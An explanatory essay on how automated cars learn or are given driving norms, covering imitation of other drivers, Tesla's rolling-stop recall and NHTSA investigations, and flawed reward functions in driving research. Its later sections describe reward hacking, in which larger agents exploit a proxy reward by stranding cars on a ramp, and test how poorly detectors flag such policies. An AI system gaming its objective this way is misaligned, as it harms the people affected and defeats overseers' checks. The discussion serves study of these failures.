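Landolfi and Dragan first considered having the car infer what it can't see. It would keep a list of possible hidden causes, such as an obstacle, and work out which one best explained the other drivers' movements. They thought it would be hard to make the list long enough. A car that doesn't know the rule about pulling over for ambulances has nothing on its list to explain why everybody is moving right. Their car therefore copies the other drivers without needing to know the reason:

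reward = original reward − β × sum of (distance from the group's average ÷ variance within the group)

The original reward covers goals such as avoiding collisions, holding a lane and staying on the road. The researchers found its weights by inverse reinforcement learning from driving in a simulator. The sum covers several features of how a car's position and heading change from one moment to the next, and compares the automated car's planned next step with the average for three groups: cars that have passed through its current position, cars now in its lane, and all cars nearby. The weight β sets how much agreement matters, and the researchers set it to 1.

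Dividing by the variance makes the car follow people only when they agree. Suppose three drivers shift left by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 metres at the same spot. The average is 1 metre and the variance is 0.01, so going straight on costs the automated car 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 points. If they shift by 0, 1 and 2 metres, the average is the same but the variance is 1, and going straight on costs 1 point. If copying the average shift costs 5 points of original reward, the car swerves in the first case and keeps straight on in the second. (These numbers are invented.)

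The simulated car copied the behaviour that the other drivers shared. When they all kept the same speed but steered differently, it matched their speed but not their steering. When they had nothing in common, it drove almost exactly as it would have without the extra term.

Landolfi and Dragan compared this "cohesive" car with one that had only the original reward, in four scenes:

- **Stalled car:** neither car can see a stalled vehicle ahead, but the human drivers swerve around it. The ordinary car crashes into it, and the cohesive car swerves too.
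- **Ambulance:** the human drivers move to the right lane to let an ambulance through. The cohesive car joins them, while the ordinary car fails to yield.
- **Speeding:** everyone else is driving slightly above the limit. The cohesive car speeds up, though not to their full speed, because its original reward still favours the limit.
- **Exit:** three cars ahead leave the highway. The cohesive car follows them, although its own route goes straight on.

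In the stalled-car scene, the cohesive car still swerved when the researchers added some random variation to the human drivers' paths. With more variation it no longer recognised the swerve, and it crashed.

In the exit scene, the car makes the opposite error and follows drivers who agree only by coincidence. If seven in ten drivers in a lane take the exit, three in a row will all take it 34% of the time, even with no hidden obstacle. Adding features makes such coincidences more likely, and Landolfi and Dragan warn that with enough features there will always be something to follow. They left the choice of β to future work.

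### Would people ride in it?

Landolfi and Dragan showed people videos of both cars in all four scenes and explained each situation. Participants rated the cars on 11 statements about matters such as safety, embarrassment and frustration, then chose which car they would rather ride in and which they would rather share the road with. The published statistics imply that there were 12 participants. The cohesive car scored significantly better overall on every group of statements, but the ordinary car had crashed in one of the videos.

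The researchers therefore removed the stalled car and ran a second study, apparently also with 12 participants. They expected fewer people to prefer the cohesive car once neither car crashed. But 83% would rather ride in it and 91% would rather share the road with it, even though it still took the wrong exit. One person wanted to ride in the ordinary car and have everyone else ride in the cohesive one.

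This evidence is encouraging but limited. Participants didn't ride in a car, and the explanations told them what the ordinary car was missing. The ordinary car also had no information about ambulances, so the study can't show whether people would prefer a car that copies other drivers to one with the rule built in.

In the speeding scene, participants in the first study rated the cohesive car as safer than the one that kept to the limit. But the speeding drivers may only have shared a habit, whereas the drivers who swerved knew something about the road that the automated car did not. The formula can't distinguish these two kinds of agreement because both produce a low variance. If every driver rolled through a stop sign, the formula would push the car to do the same.

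### A rolling stop with seven conditions

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which can steer, accelerate and brake but requires the driver to supervise it. On October 20, 2020, the company sent a limited group of owners testing the beta version a software update with a "rolling stop" function, which let the car go through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h) without stopping.

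NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) sets out how the function worked. Tesla submitted the report to NHTSA, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety in the United States. The car would roll through only if it met all seven conditions:

1. The function was on in the FSD Beta profile settings.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
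4. It had detected no relevant moving cars near the intersection.
5. It had detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had sufficient visibility as it approached.
7. Every road entering the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

Otherwise it came to a complete stop.

Tesla met NHTSA to discuss the function on January 10 and 19, 2022, decided on a recall the next day, and filed the report on January 27. The recall covered 53,822 Model S, 3, X and Y cars. Owners didn't need to visit a workshop, because another software update, due in early February, would disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. In its notice to owners, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, Tesla says it issued the recall "proactively", although it had already met the regulator twice.

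According to the recall report, the function "is designed to allow" these rolling stops, so they were not a bad habit that the software learned from human drivers. Engineers chose the speed, the exceptions and the switch in the settings. The conditions they set resemble the descriptive norm that Feest observed, of rolling through empty crossings. By the test from the four-way stop, better sensors or more training would not have removed the behaviour, because the cars were doing what Tesla intended, even though it was illegal.

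The rolling-stop function was fairly cautious, and the car was meant to use it only when nobody was nearby. It also saved very little time. Compared with rolling through at 5.6 mph, braking to a stop at 2 metres per second squared and accelerating back at the same rate takes about 1.25 seconds longer, plus the time the car stands still.

Conditions 4 and 5 were the weak ones because they depended on what the car detected. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat the crossing as empty and roll through. The law requires a stop regardless of what the driver sees, so it also protects people the driver has overlooked.

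A risk that seems negligible to one driver can also matter to a manufacturer, because rare mistakes add up across a fleet. If each of the 53,822 cars rolled through two crossings a day and failed to detect somebody in its path once in every million crossings, the fleet would make that mistake about every nine days. A human driver with the same habits and error rate would make it about once in 1,370 years.

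The lack of known crashes over 15 months is some evidence that the function was safe, but the recall report doesn't give the number of rolling stops the cars made, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from it. The cars also had human drivers who could brake.

NHTSA still had concerns about stop signs after Tesla disabled the function. In February 2023 Tesla recalled 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. The problems included incomplete stops, driving straight on from turn-only lanes and responding poorly to changes in the speed limit (Krisher, 2023, *Tesla recalls all 362,758 vehicles with Full Self-Driving Beta*). In its tests, NHTSA had found an unreasonable safety risk because of "insufficient adherence to traffic safety laws". Tesla agreed to the recall but did not agree with NHTSA's analysis. NHTSA also warned that some manoeuvres could infringe "local traffic laws or customs" (as quoted in Fortune,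 2023).

### Choosing which drivers to learn from

Later in 2023, Tesla was preparing version 12 of FSD, which would learn much more of its driving from people. On August 26 Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, livestreamed a 45-minute drive using it. According to *Elon Musk's Sneak Peek at Tesla Full Self-Driving V12*, he said that basically none of the more than 300,000 lines of control code in version 11 remained. Tesmanian's *Elon Musk Shows Tesla FSD Beta V12 Live Test Drive on X* quotes him as saying that no line of code instructed the car to stop at a stop sign, and that when it gave a cyclist room it was "just doing what people do".

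According to InsideEVs' account of the drive, however, Ashok Elluswamy, who led Tesla's Autopilot software, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people actually stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey the signs because regulators insisted. Even so, at one intersection the car slowed down but crossed the painted line without stopping completely.

The 0.5% is far below the 15% that Feest recorded without cross traffic and the 24% from the Connecticut cameras. Tesla may have used a stricter definition of stopping, since a car can measure its own speed while an observer at the kerb judges it by eye. Without the underlying data, the 0.5% is best treated as an unverified company claim.

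Tesla also selected its training clips. Greenspun (2023) reproduces a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk in which Dhaval Shroff, a Tesla engineer, says the company used clips of human drivers only "when they handled a situation well". Musk told the people grading the videos to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Tesla North's *Tesla Developed FSD 12 in 8 Months* (2023) quotes Shroff as saying that the car's path would now come from a network trained on millions of human examples, instead of from rules as in the older software.

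Selecting which clips to train on changes the norm that the car learns. Imitation learning on every clip reproduces what drivers do. If graders discard the clips they disapprove of, the car instead learns the driving they approve of, which is closer to a prescriptive norm. But if the approved behaviour is rare, graders have to reject almost all the other clips for it to make up most of what remains. The table shows what share of the remaining stop-sign clips would show a full stop if graders kept 90% of full stops and rejected most rolling ones.

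| Drivers who stop fully | All clips kept | Graders reject 90% of rolling stops | Graders reject 99.9% of rolling stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Elluswamy's figure) | 0.5% | 4.3% | 81.9% |
| 15% (Feest's figure) | 15% | 61.4% | 99.4% |

Given Elluswamy's figure, if graders remove nine in ten rolling stops, almost every driver in the remaining training set still rolls. Even if they remove 99.9%, nearly a fifth of the remaining clips show a rolling stop. If those drivers rolled at 4 mph and the network learns by minimising its average squared error in speed, it will learn to cross the line at about 0.7 mph instead of stopping.

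Tesla could instead discard every rolling stop, but then it would have to record about 200 stop-sign crossings for each usable clip. It could also give each full stop more weight in training. For full stops to make up 99% of the training examples, each would have to count almost 20,000 times as much as a rolling stop. Musk's phrase "artificially trained" could describe any of these methods, or a different one.

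Choosing good drivers would help less than choosing good clips. If drivers come to a full stop at only one crossing in 200, even most of the best drivers probably roll through. The Robot Report says Tesla selects by driver, with employees identifying the best ones for the software to copy.

Imperfect selection can also teach the car to stop in the wrong circumstances. Feest found that 78% of stops with cross traffic were full stops. If the graders keep 90% of full stops and 10% of rolling ones, full stops would make up 97% of the remaining clips with cross traffic, but only 61% of those without it. A network trained on these clips would be more likely to stop because another car is coming than because there is a sign.

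The graders' standard also matters, because a passenger may well give five stars to a smooth rolling stop that a pedestrian waiting to cross would rate lower.

The 2022 function was much easier to inspect and disable than a network that learns rolling stops from clips. NHTSA could read the function's seven conditions, and Tesla could disable the behaviour with one update. The network has no list of conditions to read and no setting that turns the behaviour off, so Tesla would have to change the training data or add a rule that overrides the network.

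### Speed profiles and federal investigations

Many drivers also speed. In 2025 Tesla offered FSD drivers speed profiles, which set how fast and assertively the car drives. SlashGear's *Man Gets Busted For Speeding* reports that in July 2026 the company removed a separate setting that let drivers cap how far the car would exceed the speed limit. The next month, police in Parker, Colorado, stopped a Tesla driver doing 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He blamed FSD, and the police replied that he was still legally responsible.

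Letting drivers pick a profile raises the same problem as letting passengers set the car's social value orientation. Outsiders also can't easily tell how much of a profile's speed comes from recordings of human driving and how much from a value an engineer set.

A car can also speed because it has misread the limit. *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits, attempted prohibited cyclist passes* (Sinkewicz, 2026) describes tests by a Belgian road-safety group in which FSD exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones tested around Brussels. *Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' One Step Closer To Recreating Human Driving* (Woodard, 2026) reports that the system also misidentified road signs. A car that mistakes a 30 sign for a 50 may still have the objective of obeying the law, so its fault is a perception error.

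The same uncertainty affects the main federal investigation into FSD's traffic violations, PE25012. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) opened the investigation on October 7, 2025, and covers about 2.9 million cars. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes, with 23 injuries and no deaths. Most of the reports involve cars that entered an intersection against a red light or moved into an opposing lane. In six of the crash reports, a car ran a red light and then collided with other vehicles.

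Some details suggest that these cars were not simply copying a common habit. At least some of those that ran a red light appear to have stopped completely first, and drivers who stop at a red light usually wait for it to change. Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where NHTSA understands that Tesla has since taken action. A fault that recurs at one intersection could come from a signal that is hard to see, an error in the map, or training on too few intersections of that kind.

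NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter dated December 3, 2025, asks for records that would help settle this. It cites 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. For every crash, it requests a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline must show how the software classified the traffic signal, whether that classification was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. The fault was in perception if the software classified a red light as green, and in the objective or the training if it recognized the red light and planned to go anyway.

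In the letter, NHTSA also asks Tesla for the causes, so it evidently had not established them by then. Ott's *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* reports that NHTSA moved the deadline for Tesla's answers from January 19 to February 23, 2026. According to Electrek, the investigation was still open when NHTSA stepped up a separate one into how FSD copes with glare, dust and other reduced visibility, which is a matter of perception rather than social norms. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* dates that step to March 2026.

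In the newest case, NHTSA received a petition on September 23, 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records that the agency opened a file, DP26010, on October 9. The file covers an estimated 1,000 vehicles and lists four incidents, with no crashes or injuries. The petitioner supplied three videos. Lambert (2026) explains in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* that this is not yet an investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving the petition, until about January 21, 2027, to decide whether to start one.

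If the allegation is true, the robotaxis could be copying human speeds, following a speed setting or failing to detect that the school zone was active. School-zone limits often apply only at certain hours or while lights are flashing, so a car can read the sign correctly and still get the limit wrong. The answer given to the driver in Colorado doesn't apply here, because a driverless taxi has nobody at the wheel to take responsibility.

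The rolling-stop recall is the only one of these cases with a published cause. NHTSA doesn't give one in either of its documents on PE25012, and the DP26010 file contains only allegations. Tesla added the speed profiles deliberately, but their existence doesn't explain why a particular car was speeding. None of these cases yet shows that a Tesla learned to break the law from human drivers.

### When to follow the traffic

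Matching other drivers can be safer than driving differently from them. A car that keeps to 55 mph when everybody else is doing 65 forces the drivers behind it to brake or change lanes. The rear-end crashes in California that Schwarting and colleagues cite suggest that unexpected behaviour is dangerous. Also, if ten drivers swerve at the same place, they have probably seen something to avoid.

This argument is much weaker for the rolling stop. Tesla's function worked only when the car had detected no relevant traffic near the intersection, so a full stop would have surprised hardly anyone except a driver close behind who expected the car to keep rolling. It's unclear from the recall report whether a following car counted as "relevant".

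The argument is weaker still in a school zone. A car doing 30 mph where the limit is 20 may match the traffic, but its braking distance is 2.25 times as long as at 20. Keeping pace helps the drivers around it while putting children crossing the road at greater risk.

A designer could therefore use other drivers as evidence about the road without treating their behaviour as permission to break the law. If everyone slows down or moves over, the car should usually do so too, because a mistake would do little harm. If everyone speeds up or rolls through a stop sign, the car learns about their habits but little about the hazards ahead. The distinction isn't perfect, since copying a swerve around a stalled car may mean crossing a solid line. A rulebook like the one Censi and colleagues propose can allow that crossing and still rank the duty to stop above convenience.

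What the car falls back on when it isn't copying also matters. Suppose human drivers go 10 mph over the limit, and each automated car exceeds the limit by 80% as much as the average for all traffic. When half the cars are automated, the average is 8.3 mph over the limit. When 90% are, it falls to 3.6 mph over. If the automated cars copied the average exactly, it would stay at 10 mph over for as long as any human drivers remained. The cohesive car in Landolfi and Dragan's simulation is more like the cars that copy only partly, because its original reward still favoured the speed limit. Waymo's cars have reportedly made rolling stops as well, so the habit could spread through several fleets even as fewer people drive.

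What most drivers do may sometimes be a better rule than the law. In that case, legislators can change the law, so that a company doesn't have to decide by itself which parts to ignore. Teslarati, citing Isaacson, reported that a federal agency was studying whether to let self-driving cars creep at stop signs as people do. A manufacturer that wants this change could publish how many rolling stops its cars have made and how often the sensors missed someone who was there.

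## Hand-written driving rewards and what optimisation does to them

Tesla's engineers wrote the rolling stop directly into the car's behaviour, so they knew what the car would do. Engineers who write a reward function decide only how to score a drive, and a training algorithm then searches for the behaviour with the highest score. The result can surprise them even when every term in the reward function looks sensible. Outsiders can rarely check a company's reward function, but they can check an academic researcher's.

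### Eight checks on published rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving. These include every such paper they found at the top conferences and journals in robotics and machine learning, plus some from respected venues that specialise in automated driving. They chose 10 of these arbitrarily for closer study. The 2023 version of their article sets out eight checks for reward functions. A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 5 is flawed, while failing any of checks 6 to 8 is only a warning.

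| Check | The problem it looks for | Papers with the problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a style of driving instead of a result | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| 2. Preference order | A drive that people agree is worse gets the higher score | 7 of 9 |
| 3. Risk tolerance | The reward favours driving even at an unacceptable crash rate | 9 of 9 |
| 4. Loopholes | The trained car behaves badly because the reward pays for it | 1 mild case |
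| 5. Missing attributes | The reward leaves out something that matters | 10 of 10 |
| 6. Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same outcome | No count given |
| 7. Trial and error | Researchers tuned the reward until the car drove well | 8 of 8 |
| 8. Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the problem, such as the length of a time step | 9 of 10 |

Checks 2 and 3 cover nine papers because the cars in the tenth apparently could not crash. Check 7 covers the eight research teams that explained how they designed their reward.

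Reward shaping means rewarding the agent for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the middle of the lane. This speeds up learning, but the behaviour isn't always good. Knox and colleagues point out that a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. Two of the shaped rewards involve social norms. One penalised the car for hesitating at a stop sign when it had the right of way, so it would lose points for waving somebody through. Another penalised it for having its turn signal on, although other drivers rely on that signal.

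Shaping is safe if it provably leaves the best policy unchanged. Suppose a car earns 1 point for every metre it moves towards its destination and loses nothing for moving away. It can drive in circles and collect points forever. If it also loses 1 point for every metre it moves away, a full circle earns nothing. None of the eight papers with shaped rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely guaranteed that shaping left the best policy unchanged.

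Knox and colleagues found no car that drove in circles, perhaps because the researchers who designed the rewards had already tuned such loopholes away. The mild case in the table is a racing game in which the cars stuck to the centre of the track instead of taking the best line, because the reward favoured staying in the centre. Many researchers call this kind of behaviour "reward hacking". Knox and colleagues object that the term wrongly implies a fault in the agent, when the agent has correctly optimised a faulty formula.

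Tuning a reward by trial and error fits it to one simulator, one learning algorithm and one length of training. This is risky because researchers typically train the final car for longer than the test versions, and nobody has checked what the reward does over that longer training.

The article's appendix gives all 10 formulas, and none has a term for the delay a car causes to other drivers. In effect, they all set the weight b from the four-way stop to zero.

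### The crash rate that a reward accepts

Check 3 takes a little algebra. Suppose a car can either stay parked or set out on a trip that ends at the destination or in a crash halfway there. If the trip succeeds with probability p, setting out and staying parked have the same expected score when

p × success + (1 − p) × crash = parked

Rearranging this gives the number of successful trips per crash:

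p ÷ (1 − p) = (parked − crash) ÷ (success − parked)

If the car crashes less often than this, its reward favours driving over staying parked.

One of the rewards, which Isele and colleagues wrote in 2018 for getting through intersections, is simple enough to calculate by hand. The car loses 0.01 points every 0.2 seconds, loses 10 points for a collision, and gains 1 point for reaching the other side. Knox and colleagues assume that a successful turn takes 4 seconds. An attempt times out after 20 seconds.

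| Outcome | Points for time | Other points | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets across | −0.2 | +1 | 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | −0.1 | −10 | −10.1 |
| Never moves | −1 | 0 | −1 |

The number of successful turns per crash is (−1 + 10.1) ÷ (0.8 + 1), or about 5.06, so the reward scores staying put the same as a policy that crashes on about one attempt in six. The path is about 0.02 km long, and the failed attempt covers half of it, so the distance per crash is (5.06 + 0.5) × 0.02 = 0.11 km.

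The strictest of the nine rewards, from a 2019 system called LeTS-Drive, deducts at least 500 points for a collision and more at higher speeds. A successful drive scores −31.42, staying parked scores −120 and a crash scores about −2,342. That gives 25 successful drives per crash, each 40 metres long, or 1.02 km per crash. (The appendix prints −515.71 for the crash, but LeTS-Drive's penalty formula gives −2,342, and only that number leads to the published 1.02 km.)

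Knox and colleagues compare these distances with human crash rates from the AAA Foundation's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths*, which covers the United States in 2014 and 2015. They say that the LeTS-Drive reward would accept a car that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk driver aged 16 or 17, and that being drunk multiplies the risk of crashing by 37. They plot the human distances but don't give the numbers, so the ones below are calculated from those two ratios.

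| Reward or driver | Distance per crash |
|---|---|
| Intersection reward | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive reward | 1.02 km |
| Drunk driver aged 16–17 | About 2,000 km |
| Sober driver aged 16–17 | About 75,000 km |

The other seven rewards have no such threshold, because a crash halfway scores more than staying parked. The reward published in 2017 with CARLA, a popular driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and deducts 0.00002 points for a completely wrecked car. The wreck therefore costs as much as losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. A car that crashes halfway along a 1 km route scores 501, against 0 for a parked car. It would have scored 1,003 by arriving, so this reward does discourage crashes that the car knows how to avoid. (One of the seven was written for the racing game, which Knox and colleagues say shouldn't be held to road-safety standards.)

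The comparison with people is rough because the human rates include only crashes reported to the police, while the simulated rates include every collision. The two tasks also consist entirely of difficult driving. But even if the car met only one such intersection per kilometre of otherwise safe road, a crash about every 6 km would still be acceptable under the intersection reward. The collision penalty would have to be about 180,000 points, instead of 10, for the reward to require a crash rate as low as a drunk teenager's on the task's 20-metre path.

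The low penalty also affects how the car drives once it has set out. Under the intersection reward, the car loses 0.05 points for each extra second it waits and about 11 points for a crash, counting the point it would have earned for getting across. So it would accept an extra crash risk of about 1 in 220 to save one second, for example by taking a smaller gap.

Researchers have a practical reason for small penalties. A car that has just started learning crashes constantly, and if every crash loses it 180,000 points, it may learn never to move. But how many crashes are acceptable shouldn't depend on how badly the car currently drives. Knox and colleagues reply that researchers can start from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the car improves.

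### A ramp where nobody merges

These checks need only the formula and a few imagined drives. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) instead trained agents on nine deliberately flawed rewards in four simulations (road traffic, an epidemic, blood-sugar control and an Atari game) and observed how the agents behaved.

In one of the traffic simulations, cars on a ramp have to merge onto a busy highway. A learned policy controls the acceleration of the automated cars. It observes their positions and speeds, and those of the cars immediately ahead of and behind them. The other cars follow a standard formula for human driving, which makes them go as fast as they can and slow down when they get too close to the car in front. The true objective is to keep commutes short without much acceleration. The proxy reward replaces commute time with the average speed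 of all the cars.

Small neural networks learned to merge the automated cars onto the highway, which slowed the traffic there slightly. Larger networks held the automated cars on the ramp. The highway cars no longer had to slow down, and because they greatly outnumbered the cars on the ramp, the average speed went up. But the average commute got much longer, because the passengers on the ramp were stuck.

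In an invented example of the same effect, 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp. Each has 1 km to go, and the simulation ends after 300 seconds.

| Policy | Highway speed | Ramp cars' speed | Average speed | Average trip time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 50 s |
| Stop on the ramp | 25 m/s | 0 m/s | 22.5 m/s | At least 66 s |

Stopping raises the average speed whenever fewer than a fifth of the cars are on the ramp. The gain is largest when only a few cars are there, so small groups fare worst under this reward.

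The automated cars sacrifice their own passengers' trips to speed up everyone else, so the policy isn't selfish in the usual sense. A more altruistic reward wouldn't help if it still measured other people's interests by average speed.

### Three kinds of misspecification

Pan and colleagues sort their nine proxies into three classes. A misweighted reward has the right features but the wrong weights. An ontologically misspecified reward uses a different quantity to represent the same idea, such as average speed instead of commute time. A reward with misspecified scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

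| Traffic proxy | Class | Did the true reward fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Penalises acceleration too little | Misweighting | No |
| Penalises lane changes too little | Misweighting | Yes, suddenly |
| Uses average speed instead of commute time | Ontological | Yes, suddenly |
| Measures speed only near the merge | Scope | Yes, suddenly |

Earlier cases fit the same scheme. The car that pushed in at the four-way stop because b was 0.1 had a misweighted reward. Sun and colleagues' car, which backed up to hold off a third vehicle, had a scope problem, because its courtesy term covered only the oncoming driver.

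An engineer can correct a misweighted reward by changing a number, but that doesn't work for average speed on the ramp. If the reward consisted only of average speed, stopping would still score higher than merging after multiplying the reward by any positive weight. The engineer has to notice that the formula measures the wrong thing, which is harder when the formula seems to work.

### Better agents, worse driving

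Pan and colleagues varied the size of the networks by factors of 100 to 10,000. On five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. On four of those five, it fell abruptly at a certain size, when the agent switched to a different strategy. Pan and colleagues call these switches phase transitions.

Other improvements could do similar harm. Letting the traffic policy control acceleration more finely left the proxy reward about the same but lowered the true reward. In the Atari game, longer training raised both rewards at first, then raised the proxy reward while the true reward fell.

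With the four remaining proxies, greater capability did not worsen performance on the true objective. One of them rewarded the Atari agent for surviving without shooting, although the true objective was the game score. Larger networks shot less, but they survived much longer and did better on both the proxy and the game score.

Stopping on the ramp presumably always had the higher proxy score, but the small networks hadn't learned to do it. The fault at the four-way stop was the opposite, since that car pushed in because it had practised too little. A team could test a small network, see its cars merge politely, and then switch to a larger one whose cars leave their passengers stuck on the ramp, and the trend in the small networks' scores would give little warning.

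Checking that the proxy rises and falls with the true reward may not reveal this problem. Pan and colleagues found that the two were positively correlated in most of their tests, even for agents that had learned to exploit the difference. Among the four environments, only the ramp with average speed as the proxy showed a negative correlation, so the check would have caught that case. The check also requires measuring the true reward, and a designer who could do that easily might not need a proxy.

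Pan and colleagues also tested whether software could detect a bad policy without knowing the true reward. They gave each detector a trusted policy, usually a small network that people had judged acceptable. The detector measured how much an unknown policy's actions differed from the trusted one's and treated large differences as suspicious. A detector's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen bad policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

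On the average-speed ramp, the three detectors scored 52.7%, 55.4% and 71.4%. The best score on any traffic task was 88.9%, at a bottleneck where the highway narrows. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one of the five tasks. These percentages are imprecise because each task had only 10 to 23 policies and one of the researchers labelled them all. A basic weakness of the approach is that it could also flag a policy for merging more smoothly than the trusted one.

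*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a similar comparison during training. It discusses a traffic simulation with the same problem and notes that people hardly ever stop indefinitely on a ramp. Its remedy is to optimise the proxy while keeping the car out of situations that rarely arise in ordinary human driving. Peschl's combined reward similarly penalised the robot for straying from demonstrated behaviour.

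This uses a descriptive norm as a safeguard. It should work well on the ramp, because stopping there is both unusual and bad, but it would not prevent rolling stops, which are common. It could even discourage a full stop at an empty crossing, because few people make one.

### Who waits when traffic flows

A term for traffic flow counts every driver, but it adds their interests together, so a small gain for many can outweigh a large loss for a few. In the invented example, each highway driver saves 10 seconds if the ramp cars stay put. A pedestrian waiting to cross would fare even worse than the ramp drivers, because an average of vehicle speeds doesn't include people on foot.

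The true objective in Pan and colleagues' simulation has a milder form of this problem. Suppose the two ramp cars wait for a while instead of forever, and each of the 18 highway drivers saves 10 seconds, or 180 seconds in total. The average commute improves as long as each ramp driver loses less than 90 seconds, so an agent that measures commute time perfectly could still hold them up for almost a minute and a half. Many drivers would call that unfair, because they expect to take turns.

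To reflect that expectation, the reward has to penalise a long wait more than the same total delay spread over many people. One option is to square each driver's delay, measured against the fastest trip of 40 seconds. Merging delays all 20 drivers by 10 seconds each, for a total of 20 × 10² = 2,000. Holding the ramp cars delays two drivers, and it scores better than merging only if each loses less than about 32 seconds. If the delays were added without squaring, that limit would be 100 seconds. A rulebook could instead set a maximum wait and rank it above traffic flow.

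Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, based on what people would pay for it, so that designers don't have to invent weights. US agencies already do this for deaths. In 2020 the Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million, the figure it uses to price small reductions in the risk of death. Using money values would give designers a better basis for the collision penalty than tuning does. It wouldn't help the two people on the ramp, though, because their loss can go unnoticed in a sum of money, just as it can in an average speed.

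### Reading a reward as evidence

Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose in *Inverse Reward Design* that an agent should not take its reward literally if engineers can't foresee every mistake in it. The designer wrote the reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations and weak evidence of what they want in others.

In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She doesn't expect it to meet lava, so her reward has no term for lava, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it. But a reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every place Alice had considered, so the robot can't tell from her reward whether she wants it to avoid lava.

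The method assumes that designers tend to pick rewards that work well in the training environment, meaning the situations they had in mind:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in training)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and β is larger for a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then inverts this to give a probability for each possible true reward.

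To see how this could help on the ramp, suppose an engineer has tested the average-speed reward only on highways with empty ramps. The true reward might add 5 points for each car stranded on the ramp, subtract 5 points or ignore stranded cars. When the ramps are empty, all three versions give any particular drive the same score, so the engineer's choice of written reward is no evidence for one over another. If they seemed equally likely before, they still do. The car now meets the invented ramp with two cars on it.

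| Plan | Stranding doesn't matter | Costs 5 per car | Earns 5 per car | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stop on the ramp | 22.5 | 12.5 | 32.5 | 22.5 | 12.5 |

A car that maximises the average over the possible rewards still stops, as it would have done under the original reward. Uncertainty alone doesn't change its behaviour, because that average is itself a single reward. The car merges only if it plans for the worst case, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made their robot cautious.

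They tested it in a small grid world. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. In the easier tests, the robot had a feature that identified lava. In the harder ones, it had only 50 raw measurements for each square, and the designer had forgotten that lava existed. In both sets of tests, the cautious robot entered lava less often than the literal one. Both robots did worse when the reward relied on a classifier that could recognise only dirt, grass and the target. The literal robot did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one square of lava for the target. The cautious robot had to infer the possible rewards from behaviour planned on the classifier's labels, which made it harder to identify where the reward was uncertain.

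These tests did not involve cars, and the method would face several problems on a road. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that planning for the worst case makes a robot avoid good surprises as well as bad ones. A car whose designers never tested it with an ambulance might not pull onto the shoulder to let one pass, because it has no evidence that driving there is acceptable. The method also assumes that designers make random errors, but all 10 of the formulas that Knox and colleagues studied lack a delay term, which looks like a systematic error.

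A more serious difficulty is that inverse reward design assumes the written reward works in the training environment. Pan and colleagues trained their cars on the same busy ramp where the failure occurred. An agent using inverse reward design would find that a nearly optimal driver stops there under the average-speed reward, and would treat this as evidence that the designer wants cars to stop. If the designer had only watched a small network merge, the agent would have learned the opposite of what they meant. The method protects against situations the designer never considered, but not against a reward that already fails in the training environment.

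Even so, it offers a fairer way to read the rewards in the 19 papers. Researchers who tuned a collision penalty by trial and error learned that a penalty of 10 was enough to produce acceptable turns in their simulator. They weren't claiming that one crash in six attempts is tolerable. A car designed to interpret the penalty this way wouldn't use the number 10 to determine how much risk is acceptable, so that limit would have to come from another source, such as a regulator.

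A follow-up, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), lets the designer write a separate reward for each training environment and combines them by the same kind of inference. An engineer could write one reward for an empty ramp and another for a full one. Each has to work only in its own setting, and the second would give the car some information about people who are waiting.

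### Driving rewards in 2025 and 2026

Knox and colleagues reviewed papers published between 2017 and 2020, but many newer rewards still combine a long list of terms. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025), which covers work in the CARLA simulator, lists rewards for reaching waypoints, finishing quickly, following navigation commands and steering smoothly, among others. It also lists a small bonus for every time step without a collision. A parked car receives this bonus too, so if the reward for progress is too small, the car maximises its total reward by staying parked.

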